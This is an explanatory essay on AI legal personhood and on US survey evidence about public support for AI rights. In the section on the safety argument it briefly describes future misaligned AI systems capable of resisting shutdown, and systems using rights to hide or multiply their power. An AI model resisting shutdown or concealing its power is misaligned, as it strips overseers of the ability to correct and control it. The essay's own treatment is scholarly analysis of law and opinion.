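# Public opinion and political feasibility of legislating rights for AI systems

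## What would a law on AI rights grant, and on what grounds?

AI rights are legal entitlements that an AI system would hold for itself, as opposed to those its developer, owner or users hold over it. Legal scholars have written about the idea since at least 1992, and the European Parliament took up a version of it in 2017. Some proposals would forbid people to mistreat an AI system, others would let it own property, and a few writers consider giving it the vote. Each of these rights would burden different people, so a bill's chances of passing depend on which rights it grants as well as on the reasons its sponsors give.

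### Persons in law

Legal personhood is the legal capacity to hold rights and bear duties in one's own name. Human beings have it because they are human, and lawyers call them natural persons. A juristic person is a non-human entity, such as a company, that the law treats as a person for practical purposes. For example, the United States Code opens with a rule that "person" in an Act of Congress covers corporations, partnerships and societies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise.

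Most juristic persons are groups of people acting together, but a few are not. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. States have recognised some persons for instrumental reasons, because it is convenient if a company, for example, can sign a lease and answer for its debts. They have recognised others for inherent reasons, on the ground that the entity deserves recognition for its own sake. In either case the state decides whether to grant recognition. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could grant AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

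The law can grant an entity some of the rights of personhood without granting all of them. Rights often come as a bundle, as *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) observes, but some entities hold rights that others lack. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article by a lawyer and a philosopher, points out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign corporations and of immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. The D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a copyright ruling about a machine-made picture, gives an older example. In the nineteenth century, books by married women qualified for copyright, but the law of coverture, which restricted a wife's legal capacity, barred the women from owning it.

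The set of rights a law grants can also grow after the law passes. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, recounts how American business corporations began with only the powers written in their charters. Courts later extended constitutional rights to them, most famously in *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on corporate political speech. Opponents of even a narrow AI statute can reasonably cite this history.

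### Four packages

Welfare protections are rules against mistreating an entity. The usual model is animal-cruelty law, which protects animals without requiring that they be legal persons. In the mid-2010s, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-advocacy organisation, asked New York courts to recognise two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as persons whom their keepers were detaining unlawfully, and lost. According to Ehrett, the appellate court reasoned that chimpanzees lack the mental abilities to bear legal duties or answer for their actions. Cruelty laws do not require those abilities. An equivalent rule for AI might forbid an owner to delete a system needlessly or to replace its goals. The owner could still do nearly anything else with the system, including making it work without pause on tasks of the owner's choosing.

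Private-law rights are the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies already have all three. Salib and Goldstein treat them as a package because a contract is of little use without the other two. Suppose an AI system agrees to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If it cannot own anything, its owner or anyone else may take the computing time. If it cannot sue a person who damages or destroys it, the other side can threaten it instead of offering it anything. It would also need a fair hearing in such disputes, so granting these three rights would also mean granting some procedural rights.

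A legislature could instead concentrate on duties and liability. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the aim was pragmatic, to give victims a legal person to claim against when nobody could trace an accident to a particular human's fault. Some lawyers have since proposed that AI agents should have legal duties and no rights at all. Chesterman objects that the manufacturer of a self-driving vehicle could direct an injured claimant to the vehicle itself, which could not pay if it owned nothing. An AI system that can be held liable therefore tends to need some property rights, unless the law makes a human or a company put up the funds in advance. Technologists attacked the Parliament's suggestion at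 the time, and according to Ehrett it has not reappeared in later resolutions.

Political rights include voting, citizenship and holding office. The ease of copying software matters most for these rights. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that a single company could gather political power by creating very large numbers of digital voters. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, but they see one reason to grant them. If AI systems had no say in a future government, it might tax away all their property. But few governments tax foreign companies and non-citizens so heavily, even though these groups lack some or all political rights, because extortionate taxes would drive away trade that benefits everyone.

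### The law today

AI systems have no rights or duties of their own under current US law. They are property, like other software, and their owners may copy, modify or delete them. Courts have not settled whether the law should class AI as a product, a service or something else, but that question concerns which rules bind the humans involved. Automated systems conclude trades and negotiate contracts every day. Chesterman explains that statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validate these deals without recognising the machine as a party, and that the user or principal is bound instead, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

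In the *Thaler* case, the judges took it as plain that machines cannot own property or sign contracts. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused. Thaler argued that companies can count as authors of works made for hire, so a machine could too. The Office's Review Board answered that such works depend on a contract, and that the program "cannot enter into binding legal contracts" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog). The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in March 2025. It reasoned that copyright belongs first to the author, so an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the Copyright Act. The ruling interpreted that statute and did not decide whether machines can be legal persons in general. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's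 appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

An AI system has no legal means of holding a company to a promise, even a sincere one. Suppose a company tells a system that it will set aside computing time for the system's own purposes if the system reports honestly on flaws in its behaviour. If the system does so and the company then changes its mind, the system cannot sue, because in law it never had a contract. Anything it did receive would belong to its owner.

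The ways around an AI's lack of legal personhood all rely on another legal person. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that an AI company sign contracts with a list of humans, who could sue if the company failed to reward the AI as agreed. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an argument by the law professor Shawn Bayern that anyone can put an algorithm in control of a limited liability company, so that the algorithm in effect exercises the company's rights. In both cases, the AI depends on humans to set up the arrangement and on another person or entity to hold the right.

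### Why the proposals call for a statute

Courts could in principle recognise AI rights before legislatures do, because American judges develop the common law case by case. Exclusion bills bar AI systems from legal personhood, declare them non-sentient, or do both. AI Frontiers notes that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person. Four states have enacted such bans. But the examples so far suggest that judges are reluctant. The New York court would not stretch an existing category to include chimpanzees. In *Thaler*, the judges were interpreting what Congress had written, and the law firm Baker Donelson's *DC Circuit Court Rules That Artificial Intelligence Cannot Solely Author Copyrightable Works* observes that they left the future of AI authorship to Congress.

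Salib and Goldstein doubt that courts or companies would put their proposal into effect on their own. They think a judge who privately thought it wise to enforce an AI's contract would still be unlikely to ignore written law that makes the AI property. They also don't expect companies to open bank accounts for obsolete systems out of goodwill.

A statute also suits the subject because its drafters can grant some rights and withhold others. The lawyers for Kiko and Tommy had to argue that the existing meaning of "person" already included chimpanzees, and a court that agreed would have opened a dispute over what else personhood entailed. A legislature can allow a certain class of AI system to own property and sue, but not to vote. It can also attach conditions, such as registration or a minimum sum held against damages, and set an expiry date. However, elected politicians have to support such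 a law publicly for it to pass.

### Two arguments for rights

The moral-status argument holds that AI systems should have rights because they have, or may have, moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake and not only for the sake of others. Much of the debate concerns subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view, or sentience, which is experience that can be pleasant or unpleasant. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) collects several versions of the argument, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's claim that certain AI systems should receive moral consideration by 2030. Scientists and philosophers have no agreed test for moral status. Theories of consciousness compete, and philosophers disagree about whether experience without pleasure or pain would be enough. If the worry is suffering, welfare protections are the natural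 remedy, since a being can suffer without being able to manage money. Some advocates go further, and Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge whom Ehrett quotes, has asked whether a sentient AI might be owed freedom of speech or protection from unreasonable searches.

The safety argument is that AI systems should have some rights because this would make humans safer, whether or not the systems are conscious. It concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers or users do not want, and in particular future ones capable enough to resist being switched off. Salib and Goldstein contend that the rights to contract, own property and sue would give such a system more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. The argument therefore favours private-law rights, but it counts against some rights that a moral case might support, such as privacy or the freedom to reproduce,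 because a system could use them to hide or multiply its power. Both the moral and safety arguments support a right to sue for harm, which would protect an AI from much of what a cruelty law would forbid. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* also quotes the view that people would have an additional reason to make deals with AI systems if the systems had moral status.

### Agreement, importance and votes

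Public opinion surveys mostly measure the share of people who agree with a proposal. The wording determines which rights they are agreeing to. Someone who thinks it is wrong to torment a sentient machine may not think it should have the right to own property. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing, and many people will give an opinion on a subject they had not considered before being asked.

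Importance is how much people care about the issue compared with everything else they want from government. A voter may favour protections for AI but never write to a representative about them or choose a candidate because of them. The number of votes a bill can gather is a separate measure, because it depends on legislators, who listen to party leaders, donors and affected industries as well as to constituents. A committee can also stop a bill before most members have had to take a position. At that stage, a small group with a great deal to lose may have more influence than a large majority with a mild preference.

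Laws against animal cruelty are familiar, and concern about animal suffering is widespread. Yet Salib and Goldstein note that the industrial-scale mistreatment of animals in factory farms is both legal and common, and they cite studies finding that many consumers will pay little to prevent it. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that animals should not suffer and still resent a law that raises food prices, and the farmers who would bear the cost have a strong reason to fight it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that humans seldom grant costly rights out of kindness. The example better supports the narrower conclusion that widespread sympathy has not been enough to change the law where the change would cost a large industry and its customers money.

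## How many people support rights for AI, and which rights?

In the 2026 wave of an American survey, 31% of respondents supported legal rights for AI, 63% agreed that AI deserves respectful treatment, and 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey began in 2021 and is run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit think tank. Gault (2026) reported the figures in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, published by the technology news site 404 Media on 8 December 2026.

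Other researchers have asked about particular rights and duties. Support was highest for holding an AI system responsible for its actions, lower for protecting it from mistreatment, and lowest for letting it vote or become a citizen. Most of these questions concern a sentient AI, which most respondents do not believe exists yet, so the answers do not reliably show how many people would give rights to today's systems.

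### Legal rights in general

In its 2023 results, the Sentience Institute reported that 38% of respondents favoured legal rights for sentient AI and 71% thought such systems deserved respect. The institute surveyed 1,232 US adults for AIMS in 2021 and 1,169 in the main wave of 2023, plus 1,099 adults for a supplement on AI safety between May and July 2023. It ran another wave in late 2024, and *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions one in 2025.

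Support for legal rights fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. The share of respondents who thought AI deserved respect fell by 12 points, from about 75% in 2021 to about 63% in 2026. Gault does not give the 2026 wave's sample size or field dates. If the sample was about as large as the earlier ones, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than four points between two waves, and both falls were larger. The share who expected sentient machines to harm people rose from 69% in 2021 to more than 82% in 2026.

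The institute's stated goal is to expand humanity's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account, and this might tempt it to write sympathetic questions. Slanted wording could raise support in every wave, but it would not explain why support fell, because according to Gault the questionnaire has not changed since 2021. Only 37% of respondents in 2026 agreed that AI belongs in the moral circle.

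The institute's method of counting makes agreement look more widespread than it is. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) explains that "agreement" includes people who only "somewhat agree", and that the total excludes people who chose "No opinion". For example, if a fifth of a sample had no opinion about legal rights and 31% of the rest agreed, only about 25% of the whole sample would have expressed support. A legislator who wants to know how many constituents favour a bill would need the lower number.

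Results also depend on where researchers find their respondents. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to two groups of American adults. They recruited 1,099 people through Ipsos and other survey panels, and matched this group to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They recruited another 1,510 through Prolific, an online platform used in much of the research on attitudes to AI. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, yet it expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI did not explain most of the gap. Studies that rely on Prolific may therefore understate sympathy for AI, even if they use what the platform calls a representative sample.

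Two years after the release of ChatGPT, only 29% of the panel group said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the experiences on the researchers' list, which included discussing AI with a friend or relative. Opinions from 2024 and earlier may not be settled, because many of the people who gave them had hardly used the technology.

"Legal rights" is a vague phrase that could mean protection from cruelty, a bank account or a vote. Martínez and Winter's *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published before ChatGPT existed, asked 1,061 US adults about more specific ideas, namely general legal protection, legal personhood and standing (the right to bring a lawsuit). It asked about each of these for sentient AI and eight other groups, including corporations, animals, the environment and people living in the future. Roughly a third of respondents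 would grant sentient AI personhood or standing in at least some cases, a smaller share than for any other group. Respondents wanted the law to protect sentient AI less than every other group except corporations.

Corporations, however, have legal personhood because it is convenient, and they have kept it even though the public feels little warmth towards them. Low sympathy for AI is therefore a bigger obstacle to a bill justified by sympathy than to one justified by convenience.

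Legal training does not seem to raise AI's rank among candidates for legal protection. Martínez and Winter cite earlier research in which law professors were less in favour of general legal protection for sentient AI than for animals or the environment. They also cite surveys in Japan, China, Thailand and the United States in which only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots. Those surveys are weak evidence of what people in Asia think of chatbots and software agents today, because they are more than five years old and concern robots, which many people picture as machines with bodies.

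One American poll found more support, but among an unusual group. In *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, the polling firm Verasight reports answers collected between 3 and 8 September 2025 from 353 people who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. Of these, 38% thought some very advanced AI systems should have limited legal rights, and 8% thought such systems should eventually have rights similar to those of humans. Another 34% wanted no legal rights for any AI, however capable, and 20% were unsure. The margin of error was ±6.8 points, so the poll cannot establish whether supporters of limited rights outnumber opponents of all rights, even within this group.

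These 353 people do not represent the public. They made up less than a quarter of the 1,519 adults surveyed, and most of the others probably have a more distant relationship with AI. Verasight's *People are less comfortable raising sensitive topics with AI* reports that 48% of the full sample were less comfortable discussing sensitive personal matters with an AI assistant than with a human they knew, while 18% were more comfortable with the AI.

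Verasight's wording is also unusual. It asked about "very advanced" AI but did not tell respondents to imagine that the AI was sentient. The option that most people chose described limited rights "such as protections and obligations", so someone who mainly wanted AI to have obligations could have picked it. The 8% figure is easier to interpret. Even among people who had turned to AI for emotional support, very few wanted it to have rights like their own.

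### Which rights people would grant

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. The survey defined subjective experience to include sights and sounds as well as feelings such as pleasure and pain. Respondents considered an AI system that they were confident had such experience, and rated how much they agreed that it should have each of many rights and duties.

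Duties received the most support. Strong majorities of both the public and the researchers agreed that such a system should be accountable for its actions, treat others well, and behave with integrity, honesty and fairness. Protections came next, with more people agreeing than disagreeing that the system deserved respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give to pets. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, to civil and political rights such as free expression, citizenship and voting, and to what Dreksler and colleagues call computing rights. These include access to energy, updates and maintenance, and the chance for the system to develop itself. Even so, 49% of the public agreed with computing rights, compared with 35% of the researchers.

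Public support for giving AI systems duties is hard to translate into law. A respondent who wants an AI system to be "accountable" may mean that the system should pay damages, that someone should switch it off, or that its manufacturer should be held responsible. Only the first would give the system itself a legal duty, and the system would then need its own money to pay. Many people may therefore support a duty without supporting the property rights needed to enforce it.

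"Respect" is similarly vague. In the 2026 AIMS results, 63% of respondents agreed that AI deserves respect and 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient. Those shares add up to 148%, so at least about 48% must have agreed with both statements. The overlap is approximate because the institute leaves out people with no opinion on each question. Roughly half of respondents, then, see respecting an AI system as compatible with keeping it under human command. That attitude is consistent with a law against mistreatment but doesn't support one that would let an AI refuse work or leave its owner.

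Dreksler and colleagues also found that support for protecting AI systems with subjective experience was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Both the public and the researchers were largely divided on whether people should protect the welfare of such systems for the systems' own sake.

This division is a problem for the moral-status argument. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to assume that an AI system had subjective experience, and many still did not accept that its welfare mattered for its own sake. So even if science proved that an AI system was conscious, which would answer the common objection that machines feel nothing, people would still disagree about whether that mattered morally. Animal advocates have much stronger public support, and they have still not managed to end factory farming.

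The table below ranks the packages of rights by support. The rows draw on surveys with different wording, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps between rows.

| Package | Examples in the surveys | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Accountability, honesty, fairness | Strong majorities (Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024) |
| Welfare protections | Respect, protection by the law, care like that for pets | More agreement than disagreement (Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024); 63% for respect (Gault, on AIMS 2026) |
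| Private-law rights | Standing to sue | Roughly a third, in at least some cases (Martínez and Winter, published 2021) |
| Political rights | Citizenship, voting | Among the least popular items (Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024) |

Public support is hardest to gauge for the private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Martínez and Winter asked about standing to sue, but that is only one of the three, and they asked about it alongside legal personhood, a phrase that may have led respondents to think of human beings. The AIMS question on legal rights does not separate contracts and property from other legal rights. Some of the 69% who rejected legal rights in 2026 may have objected to robots voting, while others may object just as strongly to a machine having a bank account. A poll that described each right in a sentence and said who would pay for it would be more useful to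 a legislator than another question about rights in general.

This order of support has been fairly stable. Dreksler and colleagues note that several earlier studies, including *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), also found strong support for duties, moderate support for protections and the least support for social and political rights. The studies were done both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the preference for protections over political rights does not seem to depend on a particular generation of AI.

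AI researchers are not obviously more sympathetic to AI rights than the public. They were less willing to grant computing rights, and they did not differ significantly from the public on whether to protect AI welfare for its own sake. They differed mainly in being much more permissive about building such systems.

### Support for banning sentient AI

Many Americans would prefer that the question of AI rights never arose. In the AIMS survey, 58% of respondents with an opinion supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, according to Pauketat and colleagues. Gault reports a figure of 68.9% for 2026.

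The Sentience Institute has also publicised a figure of 69% for 2023, seven points above the main series figure. The higher number probably comes from the safety supplement of May to July 2023. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, explain that the supplement framed the subject in terms of risk, while the main survey has a clear moral framing. The supplement included the same statement about a global ban, alongside questions on extinction and the control of powerful AI. Support in the main waves rose by 11 points in five years, but comparing the 69% from 2023 with the 68.9% from 2026 would wrongly suggest no change.

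Dreksler and colleagues, by contrast, found no majority for a ban in May 2024. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. But 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 31% disagreed. Each respondent saw a random seven of fourteen statements, so roughly 400 members of the public answered each one, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap of 25 points or more with AIMS.

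Part of the gap arises because AIMS percentages leave out people without an opinion. Dreksler and colleagues offered a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and an "I don't know" option, and about 28% of the public took neither side on each statement. Counting only people who took a side, as AIMS does, raises support for the statement about developers from 41% to 57% and support for a government ban from 31% to 43%. The 57% is not far below the 66% that AIMS recorded later that year, but the 43% is still well below it.

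Differences between the questions probably explain much of the rest. AIMS respondents considered a global ban on "sentience", a word familiar from science fiction. The other survey used the drier term "subjective experience", and its respondents may have seen several ways to express caution. For example, 66% of the public agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, and 85% agreed that developers should begin putting safeguards in place. People worried about sentient AI may support a ban when it is the main precaution offered, but feel less need for one after endorsing regulation. Differences between survey panels could add several more points. Using identical wording, Pauketat and colleagues found 57% support for a ban among their Prolific respondents, nine points lower than in their main sample. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require an experiment that gives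 both versions to similar people at the same time.

The researchers' answers were clearer. Two-thirds opposed a government ban, and 59% disagreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience. They were split on whether to regulate immediately, with 41% in favour and 40% against. A legislature that consulted only technical experts would therefore hear much less support for restrictions than it would from its constituents.

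Someone can want to ban companies from creating machines that can suffer and still want decent treatment for any that are created anyway. In the 2026 AIMS results, 68.9% backed a ban and 63% thought AI deserved respect, so at least about 32% must have held both views. Still, in the 2023 supplement, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis found that people who saw AI as more threatening were less likely to support a bill of rights to protect the well-being of sentient AI. This was a correlation, and they call for experiments to test whether fear reduces moral concern.

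Support for banning sentient AI also does not amount to support for exclusion bills, which deny AI systems legal personhood but leave companies free to build sentient AI. A voter who backs a global ban wants to restrain developers, and might be disappointed by a law that only restricts future legal claims on behalf of AI systems.

### Sentient AI and today's AI

Researchers use conditional questions to ask what should happen if an AI system were sentient, leaving aside whether any system is. Some questions in the 2023 AIMS supplement begin "If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer" and continue with a duty, such as paying more attention to the model's welfare. Dreksler and colleagues similarly specified a system that respondents were confident had subjective experience. Asking in this way usefully separates people's moral views from their guesses about the technology. But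 the answers may not reflect support for a bill that takes effect next year, because it would apply to the systems that exist then.

Only a minority of Americans think existing AI systems are sentient. In the 2023 AIMS data, 20% of respondents thought some AI was already sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was. In November and December 2024, 17% of the main sample thought sentient AI existed, 45% thought it did not and 38% were not sure. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for a probability in May 2024, the median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers.

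A short calculation shows how much the condition matters. Suppose that 20% of people think AI is sentient now and that 38% of them support legal rights for it, which are the AIMS figures from 2023. Suppose also that 5% of everyone else supports legal rights for present systems. Overall support would then be:

0.20 × 0.38 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.116, or about 12%.

That is less than a third of the 38% who said yes to the conditional question. The 5% is an assumption, since the surveys did not measure it. People who believe that AI is sentient may also be more supportive than average. If 70% of them backed legal rights, the total would be 18%. The people who are unsure could matter even more, because there are so many of them. Using the 2024 figures on belief, if 38% of the believers, 20% of the unsure and 5% of the disbelievers supported rights, the total would be about 16%. These sums only illustrate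 why a conditional question overstates the support that a bill covering today's systems could expect, and are not estimates of real support.

The conditional answers may be a better guide to the future, when more people may believe that AI is sentient, but only if respondents accept the condition. Someone who finds the idea of a sentient machine absurd may answer no out of irritation. Others may be thinking of current products, whatever the question says. Gault quotes Janet Pauketat, who led the AIMS project, as saying that people react against including sentient AIs "as if they were already here". If so, some of the recent fall in support reflects feelings about chatbots, job losses and data centres, and the 31% may be a poor indication of how Americans would respond to a machine they believed could suffer.

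Some survey questions mix a forecast with a preference. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a comparison of 212 members of the public with 76 people who work on AI, includes a question on whether an AI system will "ever need to be granted protections similar to human-rights". A respondent could answer yes because they think a sentient machine is likely by 2100, yet oppose any such law today, or answer no because they think such a machine is impossible, yet agree that a being that suffers ought to have protection. The answers therefore don't show how either respondent would regard a bill in the current legislative session.

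People's estimates of when AI will become sentient vary widely with how the question is asked. In the 2023 AIMS data, the median guess was five years away, or 2028. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which AI with subjective experience would be 50% likely, and the median answer was 2050 among both AI researchers and the public. They asked other respondents how likely it was by a fixed date, and the public's median for 2034 was 30%. The public also gave a median chance of 25% that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Politicians could cite these surveys to argue either that the matter is urgent or that it can wait a generation.

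A statute that protected only sentient AI would require someone to decide which systems were sentient. Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and researchers how likely it was that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience, and the median answer in both groups was 60%. Both groups wanted to hear from several kinds of expert, above all technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and specialists in AI ethics. A majority of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Among the researchers, only a minority thought so for any task on the list. People may therefore come to see a system as conscious because of the work it does, while many of the experts they trust do not.

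Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be, on a scale from 0% to 100%, that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, while its median estimate of the chance that the AI systems of May 2024 had subjective experience was 5%. For the typical respondent, those systems fell far short of the threshold for moral consideration, which is a much weaker commitment than a legal right. Comparing medians can, however, hide a minority who think the threshold has already been passed.

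## What changes people's answers, and where might opinion go?

People become less hostile to rights for AI when they learn that companies and rivers already have legal rights. For *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, published two years before ChatGPT was released, Gabriel Lima and four colleagues tested several ways of introducing the idea to 1,270 US residents. The most effective introduction shifted answers moderately, but on average participants still rejected ten of the eleven rights in the survey.

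Later research links support for AI rights to a belief that AI can feel and to regular use of an AI companion. Most of this evidence is correlational. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to imagine the world ten years after the first conscious AI. The median expert thought that half of citizens would want such systems protected from harm and that 30% would want them to have further civil rights.

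### Opposition before any argument

Lima and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked how strongly they agreed that robots or AI programs should have each of 11 rights. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The rights were to sue and be sued, hold assets, enter contracts, own copyright, speak freely, have a nationality, choose an occupation, receive pay, keep information private, stay "alive", and be free from cruel treatment.

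Only freedom from cruel treatment had a positive average, and at 0.17 it was barely above neutral. Free speech and copyright came next, at −0.39 each. Participants objected most to AI holding assets (−0.98) and having a right to life (−0.96). They also objected to AI making contracts (−0.86), suing or being sued (−0.83) and having a nationality (−0.81).

All three private-law rights were therefore among the four least popular. Surveys that asked only about legal standing had not shown how people would react to an AI owning property. In this sample, people reacted slightly worse to that than to an AI having a nationality. Participants also disliked a right that included being sued, so many people who want AI to be "accountable" may not mean that the AI itself should be liable.

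Participants under 35 were less opposed than older ones, and liberals and moderates were less opposed than conservatives. These gaps were about 0.2 to 0.3 points, much smaller than the gap between the most and least popular rights. A young liberal audience would therefore be somewhat more favourable to AI rights, but most of the rights would still lack majority support. Support was also higher among people who already viewed AI and robots more positively.

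### Companies, rivers and legal persons

After the first round of ratings, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four sets of illustrated cards. Each set had six to nine cards and corrected what the researchers considered a misunderstanding about legal personhood. Participants spent an average of 98 seconds on the cards and had to answer a question about them correctly to continue. They then rated all 11 rights again.

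| What the cards explained | Participants | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human entities, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River, already hold rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| The law does not require a legal person to be human | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about the requirements for legal personhood | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

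The effects in the table are standardised, meaning each is the change in the average answer divided by the typical spread of answers. Researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. On the original answer scale, the examples of non-human rights-holders raised the average by 0.41 points, less than half the distance between "somewhat disagree" and "neither agree nor disagree".

These examples raised support most for the private-law rights, which people had disliked most at first. Support rose by 0.60 points for suing and being sued, 0.58 for contracts and 0.55 for holding assets. Lima and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the cards mentioned that companies can sue and make contracts. Participants may have found the analogy with companies persuasive, or they may simply have repeated a fact they had just read.

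The comparison with women and slaves had the least effect. The researchers think participants did not connect past injustice against humans with the position of a machine. The example of a company requires fewer assumptions, because people can accept that a company can own a building without believing that it can suffer or that denying it rights would be unjust.

Support for freedom from cruel treatment hardly changed under any set of cards, perhaps because the cards concerned legal personhood, and people don't think an entity needs to be a legal person before the law can forbid cruelty to it. Lima and colleagues argue instead that support had little room to rise, because this was the only right participants already favoured. That is less likely, because the average was only 0.17 on a scale that ends at 2.

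The average response did not shift from disagreement to agreement for any of the rights. Of the participants who opposed AI rights overall at the start, about 17% favoured them by the end. The rest were still opposed or neutral, even though they had just read one-sided material.

### What a quick shift in a survey can show

The experiment had no group that rated the rights twice without reading any cards. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped for a change and answered accordingly. Lima and colleagues think this had minimal influence, partly because answers consistently moved in a positive direction. But participants trying to please the researchers would also have become more positive, since all four sets of cards leaned towards AI rights.

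Random assignment provides a better defence. Participants in every group rated the rights twice and could guess the study's purpose, but ratings changed by 0.41 points among those who read about companies and rivers and by only 0.13 among those who read about women and slaves. Even if repetition and politeness caused all of the smaller change, the examples of non-human rights-holders would still have added about 0.28 points. This rough estimate assumes that both groups felt equal pressure to please the researchers. It is better evidence for the ranking of the messages than for the size of any one effect.

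Participants gave their second ratings minutes after seeing the cards, so we can't tell whether the change lasted a week. They also saw no opposing arguments. In a legislature, opponents would respond to the example of companies by warning about corporations that escape responsibility or robots that own land. Lima and colleagues recommend an experiment that includes opposing arguments. So far, their results show that ignorance of the law accounts for some of the opposition to AI rights, but they don't show how a public campaign would turn out.

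The sample was younger, more liberal and more educated than the country. The researchers repeated the study on 164 people whom the survey firm Qualtrics selected to match the US population on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the rights similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 before the cards and 0.66 after. However, the second sample had only about 40 people for each set of cards, too few to confirm that the same set works best on the general public.

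### Wording a right as a rule for people

Some participants read an indirect statement that did not present the robot as the holder of a right, such as "Valid contracts can have robots as parties". Others read a direct statement about what robots should be able to do, or an explicit one that used the word "right". For contracts, the indirect wording raised initial support by at least 0.46 standard deviations compared with either alternative. This was about as large a difference as the most effective set of cards made.

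The one proposal that people liked also had noticeably less support when it was worded as a robot's "right against cruel punishment or treatment" than when it was worded differently. Lima and colleagues infer that people think cruelty to AI is unacceptable but do not regard a right as a reasonable way to prevent it. More generally, they suspect that indirect wording sounds like a new duty for humans and companies. A sponsor of welfare protections could therefore write a bill that restricts what owners may do, as animal-cruelty laws already do.

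Indirect wording did not always help. The statement "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" attracted less support than a direct or explicit right to life. It says that people would lose the ability to switch off a machine, and participants may have disliked that more than an abstract right. Statements about pay and copyright also got the most support when they included the word "right". Describing the AI as "fully autonomous" raised initial support slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations.

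These differences also make surveys harder to compare. If pollsters ask in one survey whether AI should have a right to own property and in a later one whether property can belong to an AI, support could appear to grow even though opinion has not changed.

### Belief that an AI can feel

People's willingness to grant robots rights also depends on the mental abilities they think robots have or will have, including thinking and feeling, according to *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2021), a survey of 439 people. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter mention studies in which people showed more moral concern for an AI described as able to feel. They add that researchers do not know how far this concern leads to support for legal protection.

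Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Digital Companionship* that labelling an AI as sentient has a limited effect on how people see it, while behaviour such as expressing and recognising emotions could do more to shape moral attitudes. If so, the design of everyday products may influence opinion more than a scientific announcement would.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of design directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with openly available weights, to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. The researchers randomly assigned each person in a census-representative sample of 2,028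 British adults to one version, which they talked to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

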